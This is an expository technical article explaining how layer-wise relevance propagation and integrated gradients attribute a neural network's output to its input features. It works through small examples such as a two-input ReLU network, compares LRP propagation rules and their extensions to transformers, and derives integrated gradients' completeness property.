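# Layer-wise relevance propagation and integrated gradients: what they show about input contributions and why they need a specific input

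## What does it mean to attribute a network's output to its inputs?

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and integrated gradients (IG) are methods for explaining one of a trained neural network's outputs for a particular input. Both assign each part of the input a number that represents how much it contributed to that output. The parts are called input features, and the full list of numbers is called an attribution. In an image classifier, the features are usually pixels, and researchers tend to show the attribution as a heatmap. In a language model, the features are tokens, which are words or word fragments.

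Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced LRP in 2015, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. An image classifier outputs a label such as "cat" without an explanation. The researchers wanted to find, for each image, which pixels counted for the label, which counted against it, and by how much, so that a human expert could check the decision. LRP passes the output back through the network, layer by layer, to the pixels.

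Three researchers at Google, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, introduced IG two years later in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). They had a wider range of networks in mind and tried the method on image, text and chemistry models. They wanted developers to be able to debug a network or extract rules from it, and doctors to see which part of a scan led to a prediction. IG adds up the network's gradients (explained below) on the way from a neutral reference input, such as a black image, to the actual input. The method is still in use. For example, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) applies it to find which input tokens most influenced a language model's output.

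### From neurons to an output score

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers, and each neuron holds a single number called its activation. The activations in the input layer are the values of the input features. Every later neuron multiplies the activations it receives by numbers called weights, adds up the products, and adds one more number called its bias. In many networks, the result then goes through the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive values unchanged and turns negative values into zero.

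*Build Your Own Neural Network From Scratch* (Donner, Geary and colleagues, 2026) works through an imaginary animal classifier. Its "human" neuron receives three activations: 0.17 for paws, 0.76 for hair on the head and 0.98 for two legs. The calculation uses weights of 0.2, 12.7 and 10, so the products are 0.034, 9.652 and 9.8, which sum to 19.486. Adding the bias of −9 gives about 10.5, which ReLU passes on because it is positive. The "dog" neuron has a sum below 4 and a bias of −5, so its total is negative and its activation is 0. Donner and colleagues warn that the example is a caricature. Nobody builds a "paws" neuron into a real network; training produces patterns, some of which people may later recognise as features.

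A forward pass runs this arithmetic from the input layer to the last layer, and the numbers at the end are the output scores. A classifier has one score per class. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) defines an attribution for only one of these scores, the target output. So the same photograph has one attribution for "dog" and another for "human".

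After training, a network's weights and biases stay the same for every input, while its activations change with the input.

The gradient measures how fast the output changes when each input feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If raising a feature by 0.01 raises the output by 0.03, the gradient for that feature is 3. Gradients are easy to compute because the software that trains networks already does it.

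### Contribution and sensitivity in a linear model

The simplest case has no hidden layers and no ReLU. The output is a bias plus a weighted sum of the features:

f(x) = b + Σ wᵢxᵢ

In a linear model, feature i contributes wᵢxᵢ to the output, a fixed weight times the feature's current value. The output's sensitivity to the feature is the gradient, which is wᵢ alone.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years from two investments: C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂. The weights show where to put the next dollar, which would add almost ten times as much to the prediction in the second investment as in the first. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the model predicts $115,000, of which $105,000 comes from the first investment and $10,000 from the second. The ranking is now reversed. Both rankings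 are correct, but only the contributions of $105,000 and $10,000 account for the prediction.

The usual terms, "local" and "global", are ambiguous here. Ancona and colleagues call the weights a "local" attribution and the products a "global" one, while *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) uses the two words the other way round. A safer term for something like wᵢxᵢ is "single-input explanation", meaning one computed from the network's processing of one given input. The weight wᵢ is not a single-input explanation, because it is the same for every input.

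The difference between sensitivity and contribution also shows up in trained networks. In *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that meteorologists use as a model of chaos, and it did so almost perfectly. They compared the network's plain gradients with attributions that weight the gradient or the activations by the input, including several versions of LRP. With signs kept, the two kinds of score were close to uncorrelated (between −0.08 and 0.02). With signs dropped, the correlation rose to at most 0.35. Reading this network's gradients as contributions would therefore have been badly misleading, though this is one network with three inputs, and the exact figures will not carry over to others.

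Even a linear model leaves open how to attribute the bias. Take f(x) = 2 + 3x₁ − 4x₂, which outputs 4 at the input (2, 1). The contributions wᵢxᵢ are 6 and −4, which add up to 2. The remaining 2 is the bias, which belongs to no feature. One can leave it out, so that the attribution explains the output minus the bias. Bach and colleagues instead consider sharing the bias equally among the features, which gives contributions of 7 and −3 and accounts for the whole output.

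They also describe a division that adds up correctly but is still a poor explanation. It splits the output in proportion to the absolute size of each product, which here gives 2.4 and 1.6. These add up to 4, as they should, but x₂ gets a positive share even though it lowered the score.

Using wᵢxᵢ also implicitly assumes that zero is a meaningful reference value, because it measures what the feature adds compared with a value of zero. For a pixel, zero may mean black. Higgs and colleagues point out that if someone has rescaled the data so that zero is the average, a feature at its average gets no credit.

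### Why the gradient at the input is not enough

A deep network has no single weight per feature, but the gradient for each feature can take the weight's place. Multiplying this gradient by the feature's value gives gradient × input, which Sundararajan and colleagues call a reasonable starting point. *Not Just a Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) describes it as an estimate of how much the output would change if the input went to zero, assuming the gradient stays constant along the way.

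That assumption can fail in a network with one feature and one ReLU. Sundararajan and colleagues use this one:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

At x = 0, the ReLU outputs 1, so the network outputs 1 − 1 = 0. The network's output rises with x until it reaches 1 at x = 1. Beyond that point, the ReLU's input is negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the network's output stays at 1. At x = 2, the network's output is therefore 1, but the gradient is 0, so gradient × input is 2 × 0 = 0.

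Yet the output rose from 0 to 1 between x = 0 and x = 2, and only one feature could have raised it, so an attribution of 0 is wrong. The error also appears abruptly. Gradient × input correctly gives 0.9 at x = 0.9, but it gives 0 at x = 1.1. The gradient at x = 2 describes how the output responds to small changes there, not how it reached its current value. Bach and colleagues had made the same objection to derivatives in 2015, on the grounds that a function's value at a point has no direct relationship to its slope there.

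This also happens outside tiny examples. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, a forerunner of the IG paper, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found it in a 22-layer image classifier of the time. They scaled the brightness of thirty random images from zero up to normal and recorded the score of the winning class along the way. The score flattened out for all thirty, and for most of them it did so by a fifth of the normal brightness. The raw scores flattened too, before the final step that squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1, so that step was not the cause.

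The network labelled one image "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938, but most of the pixels with large gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. Setting those regions to black, to test whether the network relied on them, raised the score slightly to 0.9966. Blacking out pixels produces an unnatural image, which can lower a score even when the pixels are unimportant, but here the score did not fall. The label therefore did not depend on those regions, and the large gradients did not show which pixels mattered.

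Shrikumar and colleagues reported a related failure with DNA. They trained a network to detect artificial sequences that contained two patterns together, GATA and CAGATG. In the sequence they show, gradient × input missed GATA, although the correct answer depended on it. (They were proposing a competing method, DeepLIFT, which found both patterns, so the example is unlikely to be a random one.)

The problem persists in newer architectures. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) argues that transformers, the networks behind current language models, can have nearly zero gradients at a token even though a modest change to that token alters the output. It adds that IG can have the same problem if the gradients are also near zero along the path from the reference input.

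### The running example: network A

A slightly larger network is enough to show why dividing an output is hard. It comes from an appendix to the 2017 paper by Sundararajan and colleagues, and its name from here on is network A:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

It has two input features, two hidden neurons and one output neuron. At the input (3, 1) the forward pass goes as follows.

- The first hidden neuron receives x₁ with weight 1 and no bias. Its activation is ReLU(3) = 3.
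- The second hidden neuron receives x₂ with weight 1 and no bias. Its activation is ReLU(1) = 1.
- The output neuron has weight 1 on the first hidden neuron, weight −1 on the second, and a bias of −1. Its sum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and ReLU(1) = 1.

(Many networks leave the ReLU off the output neuron. Network A has one, and it matters.)

The output is 1. How much of it is due to x₁ and how much to x₂? We can see that x₁ pushes the output up and x₂ pushes it down, but the amounts are less clear.

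At (3, 1), all three ReLUs pass positive values, so near that point the network computes x₁ − 1 − x₂, with gradients 1 and −1. Gradient × input therefore attributes 3 to x₁ and −1 to x₂. These add up to 2, but the output is 1, because the method leaves out the bias of −1.

Another approach is to remove one feature at a time by setting it to zero. Removing x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so its contribution is 1. Removing x₂ raises the output from 1 to 2, so its contribution is −1. The two contributions add up to 0, although the output is 1.

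One could also start from (0, 0), where the output is ReLU(−1) = 0, and add the features one at a time. Now the changes must add up to 1, but each feature's change depends on the order. If x₁ is added first, the output rises from 0 to 2, and adding x₂ then lowers it to 1. If x₂ is added first, the output stays at 0, because x₂ lowers a sum that is already negative and ReLU turns any negative sum into 0. Adding x₁ then raises the output to 1.

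| Way of dividing the output | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Setting one feature at a time to zero | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Starting from (0, 0), x₁ first | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Starting from (0, 0), x₂ first | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In a linear model, all four rows would be identical, with wᵢxᵢ in each place. Here they differ because the ReLU on the output neuron makes the effect of x₂ depend on whether x₁ is already present. x₂ could be said to reduce the output by 1 or not at all. The forward pass doesn't determine which answer is right, so someone has to choose a rule for dividing the output among the inputs and defend that choice.

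## How does layer-wise relevance propagation divide an output among the inputs?

LRP works backwards from the output, one neuron at a time. A neuron's relevance is the share of the output that has reached it in this backward pass. Dividing that share among the neuron's inputs is close to the linear case, because a neuron is a linear model followed by a ReLU. The method still requires a choice of rule for this division.

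### The backward pass

The procedure of Bach and colleagues has five steps.

1. Run the network on the input and store the activation aᵢ of every neuron.
2. Pick the output score to explain, and make its value the relevance of that output neuron.
3. From each neuron k with relevance Rₖ, send a message to every neuron i that feeds it. The message is Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ / Σₕ aₕwₕₖ) · Rₖ, where wᵢₖ is the weight from i to k and the sum runs over all the neurons h that feed k.
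4. Add up the messages that arrive at each neuron i. The total is its relevance Rᵢ.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 layer by layer until the messages reach the input features.

The "human" neuron from the imaginary animal classifier illustrates step 3. Its inputs contributed 0.034 (paws), 9.652 (hair on the head) and 9.8 (two legs), for a total of 19.486. If this neuron is the output, its relevance is its activation, 10.486. Paws get 0.034/19.486 of that, or about 0.02, while hair gets 5.19 and legs get 5.27.

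A neuron that the ReLU has switched off has an activation of 0 and so gets no relevance. The ReLU needs no rule because it has one input and one output, so there is nothing to divide. For the same reason, Bach and colleagues can apply the method to activation functions that have no derivative. The method also takes little compute, since it needs one forward and one backward pass, as Arras, Arjona-Medina and colleagues (2019) point out in *Explaining and Interpreting LSTMs*.

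The messages conserve relevance for a simple reason. The fractions at neuron k share a denominator, and their numerators add up to that denominator, so the fractions add up to 1 and the messages add up to Rₖ. Every message that leaves one layer arrives in the layer below. Summing all the messages by sender or by receiver must give the same total:

Σᵢ Rᵢ = Σᵢ Σₖ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σₖ Σᵢ Rᵢ←ₖ = Σₖ Rₖ

Applying this at every layer makes the relevances of the input features add up to the output score. Arras and colleagues compare this principle to Kirchhoff's law for electric circuits, under which the current entering a junction equals the current leaving it.

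### Why conservation is not enough

Conservation rules out very little. Giving the entire score to the first pixel would conserve relevance, and so would the division by absolute size from the previous section, which Bach and colleagues offer as their counterexample. That division gives every feature the same sign as the output, which isn't believable for most classification problems. If the score for "cat" is positive, for example, every pixel counts as evidence for a cat.

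The message formula in step 3 avoids this fault. If an input's contribution and the neuron's sum have opposite signs, the input's fraction is negative, so the relevance it gets has the opposite sign to the neuron's relevance.

Bach and colleagues also mention a possible ordering constraint. If two inputs both push a positive sum up, the one that pushes harder should not receive less relevance. This excludes the rule that favours the first pixel but allows division by absolute size, which keeps positive contributions in order. They define LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm, and they accept that several algorithms with different results can satisfy those constraints.

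### The rules and the defects they repair

The formula in step 3 has trouble with biases, with sums near zero and with noise.

The bias comes first. Write zₖ = Σₕ aₕwₕₖ + bₖ for the neuron's full sum before the ReLU. The formula above leaves bₖ out of the denominator, so the inputs share out everything, including whatever the bias did. Bach and colleagues also give a version of the basic rule that keeps it in:

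Rᵢ←ₖ = (aᵢwᵢₖ / zₖ) · Rₖ

The inputs now get Rₖ · (1 − bₖ/zₖ) in total, and the bias gets the rest. Arras and colleagues picture the bias as an extra neuron with an activation of 1. That neuron has no inputs, so its relevance stays there. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, count this relevance as preserved, but note that one can also share it equally among the inputs or leave the bias out.

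Dividing the bias's relevance equally among the inputs gives some to inputs that have no effect on the neuron. This is one way a feature can receive relevance even though the output does not depend on it, a fault that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists for some LRP rules. Leaving the bias out of the denominator can reverse signs. For example, suppose a neuron has input contributions of 1 and −2 and a bias of 3, so that its sum is 2, and its relevance is also 2. With the bias in the denominator, the inputs get 1 and −2 and the bias gets 3. Without it, the denominator is −1 and the inputs get −2 and 4, so the input that lowered the sum appears to have raised it.

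The next defect appears when contributions nearly cancel. Suppose a neuron has relevance 1, no bias, and contributions of 5 and −4.99. The denominator is 0.01 and the messages are 500 and −499. They add up to 1, as they should, but they are useless as an explanation. The epsilon rule pushes the denominator away from zero by a small constant ε:

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢwᵢₖ / (zₖ + ε · sign(zₖ)) · Rₖ

With ε = 0.25, the messages shrink to about 19.2 and −19.2, but relevance is no longer conserved. Before rounding, the messages add up to only 0.04, and the stabiliser absorbs the other 0.96. A very large ε would absorb nearly all of it.

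The gamma rule, which Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2019, deals with the same cancellation by strengthening the positive weights. With w⁺ for a weight that is positive and 0 in place of one that is negative, it reads:

Rᵢ←ₖ = aᵢ(wᵢₖ + γwᵢₖ⁺) / Σₕ aₕ(wₕₖ + γwₕₖ⁺) · Rₖ

If the 5 came through a positive weight and the −4.99 through a negative one, γ = 1 turns them into 10 and −4.99, and the messages are about 2 and −1. The gamma rule is mainly used to reduce noise. In networks with many layers, gradients fluctuate sharply between neighbouring inputs, which makes the basic rule's heatmaps speckled. Achtibat and colleagues call gamma the best practice for such noisy cases. They found pronounced noise in vision transformers but no visible noise in language models, so they use gamma only for vision transformers.

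The alpha-beta rule separates the positive contributions from the negative ones and divides relevance within each group:

Rᵢ←ₖ = (α · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁺ / Σₕ(aₕwₕₖ)⁺ − β · (aᵢwᵢₖ)⁻ / Σₕ(aₕwₕₖ)⁻) · Rₖ, with α − β = 1

Here ⁺ and ⁻ keep only the positive or only the negative values. (Bach and colleagues write a plus sign before β and require α + β = 1, so their β = −1 is β = 1 in most later papers.) Positive and negative values can't cancel each other in a denominator, and no stabiliser absorbs relevance. *Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2016) recommends α = 2 and β = 1 because it gives "nice-looking and sharp heatmaps". The paper also describes α = 1 and β = 0, which ignores negative contributions and which other papers call the z⁺ rule when the activations are positive.

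The alpha-beta rule fixes in advance the total relevance that positive and negative contributions receive, whatever their sizes. With α = 2 and β = 1, contributions of 5 and −4.99 get 2 and −1 times the neuron's relevance. That split seems reasonable, but contributions of 5 and −0.01 would get the same one, so a small amount of counter-evidence counts as much as a large amount. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the formula needs an exception, because otherwise the neuron would pass on twice the relevance it holds.

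### Network A at (3, 1)

At the input (3, 1), network A outputs 1, so the relevance at the output is 1. The output neuron receives contributions of 3 and −1 from the hidden neurons and −1 from its bias. Each hidden neuron has a single input feature and no bias, so under the basic rule all its relevance passes to that feature, and the split between the features depends only on the rule used at the output neuron.

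| Rule at the output neuron | x₁ | x₂ | Bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, bias takes its share | 3 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Basic, bias left out | 1.5 | −0.5 | none | 1 |
| Gamma (γ = 1), bias left out | 1.2 | −0.2 | none | 1 |
| Alpha 2, beta 1, bias left out | 2 | −1 | none | 1 |
| Alpha 1, beta 0 | 1 | 0 | none | 1 |

In the first row, the denominator is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, so each contribution stays the same. The features therefore get the same numbers as under gradient × input. In the second row, the denominator is 2, which halves both contributions. Feature x₁ gets less credit because it is now assigned part of the bias. In the last row, x₂ gets nothing, although the output would be 2 without it.

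All five rows conserve relevance, and two match rows in the earlier table for adding one feature at a time. Alpha 2, beta 1 gives the same result as adding x₁ first, and alpha 1, beta 0 gives the same result as adding x₂ first. So the contribution LRP assigns to x₂ still varies, but with the choice of rule instead of the order of adding features.

### Why practitioners mix rules

Different layers of a network can use different propagation rules. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (Sixt and Landgraf, 2022) recounts that in 2017 Montavon and colleagues proposed the z⁺ rule for every layer except the first. This rule gives clean, entirely positive heatmaps, but they hardly change when a different class is selected, which is a serious fault in an explanation of a particular score.

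In 2020 Kohlbrenner and colleagues tried using the z⁺ rule in an image classifier's convolutional layers, which come first and detect local patterns, and the basic rule in the fully connected layers at the top. These heatmaps did change with the class. That makes sense, because the top layers combine evidence for one class with evidence against it from other classes, and a rule that discards negative contributions loses this information. Smoothing is more useful in the lower layers, where thousands of small contributions cancel erratically. Sixt and Landgraf argue that the mixture works only because convolutional layers exchange little information between distant parts of an image. If the last convolutional layer has an 8 × 8 grid, the top layers can brighten or dim the cells of that grid, but the pattern from the convolutional layers below stays the same.

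*Local Additive Feature Attribution* nevertheless reports that such combinations follow the model's behaviour better than any single rule. The settings vary widely. Arras and colleagues mention a small ε as a good choice for convolutional networks that process text, and the z⁺ rule in all hidden layers as a common default for images. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* (2026), which applies LRP to a large model of the atmosphere, uses ε = 0.25 in the model's convolutional and linear layers. Montavon and colleagues, in their 2019 overview, advise users to inspect the layers of their network and to ask the person who will read the explanation what kind is easiest to understand. This advice is sensible for making a readable picture, but a reader's preference isn't evidence of what the network did.

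### Deep Taylor decomposition

The choice of rule can change how the output is divided among the inputs. Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, was meant to provide a theory for choosing the rule.

The idea starts from Taylor's theorem, which estimates a function near one point from its value and gradient at another. Choose a reference point x̃ where the function is zero, known as a root point. Then, with gᵢ for the gradient at x̃,

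f(x) ≈ Σᵢ gᵢ · (xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)

Each term is a feature's contribution, calculated as its change from its reference value times the slope. For a ReLU network, the formula is exact if x and x̃ lie in the same linear region, meaning that no ReLU switches on or off between them.

For a whole network, good root points are hard to find. The nearest one may differ from the image by a change too small to see, and the gradients are noisy. So Montavon and colleagues apply the theorem to one neuron at a time. Start at the actual activations and move them in some direction v until the neuron's sum reaches zero. That is the root point, and it leads to the message

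Rᵢ←ₖ = (wᵢₖvᵢ / Σₕ wₕₖvₕ) · Rₖ

Each direction gives a different rule. The output neuron of network A, whose inputs are 3 and 1, shows how.

| Direction of the search | Root point | x₁ | x₂ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrink both activations in proportion | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | −0.5 | Basic, bias left out |
| Shrink only those with positive weights | (2, 1) | 1 | 0 | z⁺ (alpha 1, beta 0) |
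| Take the shortest way | (2.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | w² |

The neuron's sum is zero at all three root points. At (1.5, 0.5), for example, it is 1.5 − 0.5 − 1. Each input's share is its weight times the difference between its actual value and its value at the root point, so x₁ gets 1 × (3 − 1.5) = 1.5 in the first row. The last row uses a rule that divides relevance in proportion to squared weights, and it gives x₂ a positive share even though its weight is negative. This is because the actual value of x₂ is 1, which is below its root-point value of 1.5, and lowering x₂ raises the output.

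To extend the argument through many layers, the theory assumes that a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a positive constant. The neuron then behaves like a ReLU with rescaled weights, so the same root points can be used again. Samek and colleagues defend this assumption for the z⁺ rule by arguing that the "constant" depends only weakly on the activation, because two nested sums dilute the dependence.

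Sixt and Landgraf's main objection is that the theory justifies too many results, because it gives no basis for choosing one row of the table above over another. The theory's recommendation is to use root points within the range of values that a layer can receive, but all three points meet that condition, and x₂ gets −0.5, 0 or 0.5 depending on which one the user chooses.

For deep networks, they prove a stronger result. If the root points stay fixed while the activations vary within a linear region, the construction reduces to the gradient times the distance from the reference, which is closely related to gradient × input. If the root points move with the activations, how they move affects the result, because each layer's formula differentiates the relevance of the layer above, which depends on the root points chosen there. The theory places no limit on this movement, so a suitable choice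 can produce any attribution.

Sixt and Landgraf also object that the root points often lie outside the input's linear region, although Taylor's theorem requires them to be inside it. They prove that going layer by layer does not enlarge this region. The constant in the relevance assumption can also hold only inside it. They tested the root points on a network with three layers, ten inputs and random weights, using 1,000 random inputs. A root point in the right region must have the same gradient as the input, but all four rules produced some root points with a different gradient. In one case, only 38.7% had the same gradient. Some root points gave the same network output as the original input, so the difference between the two could not explain the output.

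The basic rule with the bias in the denominator has this problem in network A. Its shares of 3 and −1 correspond to a reference point of (0, 0). The output neuron's sum is −1 at that point, so its ReLU outputs 0 and has a gradient of 0. A Taylor expansion around that point would therefore assign 0 to both features.

The test refuted the guarantee using an untrained network, which is acceptable for that purpose. The individual rules may still produce useful attributions, but this has to be established by testing them. Deep Taylor decomposition is still helpful because it identifies the comparison implicit in each rule, so a user can judge whether it is the comparison they want.

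### The rules for transformers

Transformers contain operations that don't fit the pattern of a weighted sum followed by a ReLU. In an attention layer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares one token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, which gives a score for each of them. The softmax function turns these scores into attention weights that are positive and add up to 1:

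sᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σₖ exp(xₖ)

The layer's output for the token is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Between these steps, normalisation layers rescale the activations to a standard size.

Early attempts left parts of this out. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the first implementations of LRP for transformers used its rules only inside the attention blocks and skipped the ordinary layers between them. Achtibat and colleagues set out to cover every operation. Their general recipe is to replace an operation f with its tangent at the actual input. Writing Jⱼᵢ for the gradient of its output j with respect to its input i, the relevance of input i is

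Rᵢ = Σⱼ Jⱼᵢ · xᵢ · Rⱼ / (fⱼ(x) + ε)

Any part of the output that the tangent doesn't assign to the inputs goes to a bias term. For a linear layer, this gives the epsilon rule again. We have to decide how to handle the bias term separately for the softmax, products of activations and normalisation.

**Softmax.** The recipe gives

Rᵢ = xᵢ · (Rᵢ′ − sᵢ · Σⱼ Rⱼ′)

where R′ is the relevance that arrives at the softmax outputs. Take two scores, 2 and 1, whose attention weights are 0.731 and 0.269, and suppose that a relevance of 1 arrives at the first weight and none at the second. The first score gets 2 × (1 − 0.731) = 0.538 and the second gets 1 × (0 − 0.269) = −0.269. The negative sign is plausible, since a higher second score would have taken weight away from the first. But the two add up to only 0.269, and the remaining 0.731 goes to the bias term.

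For the softmax, Achtibat and colleagues deliberately give up strict conservation. A softmax over N scores still outputs 1/N for each when all the scores are zero, so part of the output does not come from the scores, and they think that part should not be attributed to the scores. They also report that most of the variants that attribute the whole output to the scores can become numerically unstable.

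A weakness of the formula is that the individual relevances depend on where zero lies on the score scale, which has no natural zero. Adding 1 to both scores does not change the attention weights or the sum of the relevances, but the relevances themselves become 0.807 and −0.538.

**Products of two activations.** Attention multiplies activations by activations, both when it compares queries with keys and when it weights the values. For a product such as 2 × 3 = 6, the tangent credits each factor with the full 6, which makes 12. The rule therefore halves both. For the attention weight Aⱼᵢ in the output Oⱼₚ = Σᵢ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ, it reads

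R(Aⱼᵢ) = Σₚ AⱼᵢVᵢₚ · Rⱼₚ / (2Oⱼₚ + ε)

and the value Vᵢₚ gets the same terms summed over j. Since a product of zeros is zero, no bias term is needed, and only ε absorbs anything. The equal split also matches what one gets by starting both factors at zero, adding them in either order and averaging. Such averages over all orders are known as Shapley values.

An unequal split is also defensible. LSTMs, an older kind of network for sequences, multiply a signal by a "gate" between 0 and 1. Arras and colleagues give all the relevance to the signal, because the gate is meant to control the flow of information, not to be information itself. They derive this rule from deep Taylor decomposition. A gate of this kind never reaches zero, so the product is zero only when the signal is zero, and the nearest root point changes only the signal. The theory thus supports giving all the relevance to the signal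 for gates, while AttnLRP splits it equally for attention, and Sixt and Landgraf criticized this kind of freedom in choosing rules.

**Normalisation layers.** RMSNorm, a common type, divides all activations by their root mean square, so doubling every input leaves the output unchanged. The tangent recipe would therefore pass no net relevance back to the inputs, because the amounts it assigns them always cancel. For the inputs 3 and 4, the first output is about 0.85, but the recipe assigns 0.54 to the first input and −0.54 to the second. *HiLRP* (2026), a version of LRP for vision transformers, includes a safeguard against this loss.

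Achtibat and colleagues want the rule for RMSNorm to have no bias term, because zero inputs should give zero outputs. The simplest such rule treats the divisor as a fixed number. Each output is then the corresponding input times a constant, so all its relevance goes to that input. *Does Aurora Encode Atmospheric Structure?* treats normalisation layers this way.

The same approach works for attention, and whether to use it is the main division among transformer rules today. As *Playing the network backward* (2026) explains, one family of rules holds both the attention weights and the normalisation statistics fixed and sends relevance only through the values. Ali and colleagues introduced this method in 2022. It treats attention as a gate, in Arras and colleagues' sense, and avoids the leak at the softmax. But a token can influence attention through its query or key while contributing little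 through its own value, and the method assigns no relevance to that influence. AttnLRP can, because it also sends relevance through the softmax and the query-key product, but it loses the relevance that the softmax absorbs. Researchers have not settled on one set of rules. *HiLRP*, for example, builds on AttnLRP's attention rules but uses a strictly conserving rule throughout.

Conservation matters most when someone adds up relevances. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses AttnLRP on models that take images or sound along with text, and compares the total relevance of the text tokens with that of the other tokens. Because the softmax and the biases absorb some relevance, those totals may not add up to the output score. They can still show which group received more relevance, but not what percentage of the score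 each group produced.

### Automating the rules: DynamicLRP

Each of these rules applies to one type of layer, so someone has to connect it to the code of every new architecture. AttnLRP's software, for instance, needs a modified copy of each model it supports. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, December 2025) introduces DynamicLRP, a system that removes this step.

DynamicLRP attaches rules to elementary operations such as addition, multiplication and softmax, of which there are far fewer than there are kinds of layer. Training software already records every operation in a computation graph to calculate gradients, and DynamicLRP propagates relevance backwards through the same graph.

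The graph stores only the values that gradients require, which aren't always enough for LRP. For c = a + b, the gradient with respect to a and b is 1 whatever their values, so the software doesn't keep them, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of c. In such cases, DynamicLRP creates a placeholder, called a "promise", and continues down the graph until it finds stored values from which it can recompute a and b. It then calculates the postponed division and applies it along the path it has already followed. With this mechanism and rules for 47 operations, Lee and Millan Arias covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in the graphs of 15 models, including Llama, Whisper and Mamba, without code for any particular model. Coverage means only that a rule exists for an operation, not that the rule is a good one.

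They checked the attributions on text and on images. For text, they used two models that answer questions about a passage. In RoBERTa-large, the token with the most relevance was inside the model's own answer 97.47% of the time and inside the correct answer 93.70% of the time. For Flan-T5-large, the figures were 98.64% and 95.06%. These figures are high, but the test is fairly easy. RoBERTa answers by marking where a stretch of the passage starts and ends, so its scores already belong to tokens in that stretch, and we would expect relevance to concentrate there. The test doesn't measure whether the attribution found the words that led the model to the answer.

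For images, Lee and Millan Arias blurred each picture step by step, once starting with the most relevant parts and once with the least relevant, and measured the area between the two score curves. A larger area means the attribution separated important parts from unimportant ones more clearly. On VGG16, an older convolutional network, DynamicLRP reached 1.77, against 1.69 for Zennit, a widely used LRP library. On a vision transformer it tied with AttnLRP at 1.46, running faster (9.7 images per second against 6.0) but using more memory (1.6 GB against 0.96 GB). The tie mostly confirms that the automation works, because they had set their rules to imitate AttnLRP's settings for this model. Those settings included a γ of 130 for convolutional layers, a γ of 0.001 for linear layers, and skipping the softmax.

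Automating the method does not settle which rules to use. For an addition, Lee and Millan Arias suggest dividing relevance between the two terms in proportion to their absolute sizes, the same formula that Bach and colleagues had used as their counterexample ten years earlier. A transformer adds each block's output to the activations that bypass the block. If the output partly cancels those activations, this rule gives both the same sign, so the attribution does not show that one opposed the other.

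## How does integrated gradients divide an output among the inputs?

IG uses only gradients of the output with respect to the input and treats everything in between as a single function f, so it doesn't need LRP's propagation rules for each kind of layer. But the user has to choose a baseline, which is the reference input against which IG measures contributions.

### The formula

Write x for the input and x′ for the baseline. The attribution for feature i is

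IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. If the input is a picture and the baseline is black, the points along the line are copies of the picture at increasing brightness. The term ∂f/∂xᵢ is the gradient for feature i at each point, and the integral averages it over the whole line. The attribution is this average gradient times xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the feature's value and its baseline value. Gradient × input has the same form with a baseline of zero, but it uses only the gradient at the input.

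Averaging the gradient fixes the failure in the one-ReLU network f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x goes from 0 to 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1, which equals the increase in the output.

### Why the attributions add up

Define g(α) = f(x′ + α(x − x′)), the network's output at each point along the line. As α increases, feature i changes at the constant rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, so the chain rule gives

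g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

By the fundamental theorem of calculus, integrating g′ from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is f(x) − f(x′). Integrating the right-hand side term by term gives the attributions. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property is called completeness. Unlike with LRP's conservation, the contributions add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, which equals the output itself only if the baseline output is zero. For the linear model f(x) = 2 + 3x₁ − 4x₂ at (2, 1), IG with a baseline of (0, 0) assigns 6 to x₁ and −4 to x₂. It does not have to assign the bias of 2 to any feature, because the bias is in both outputs and cancels.

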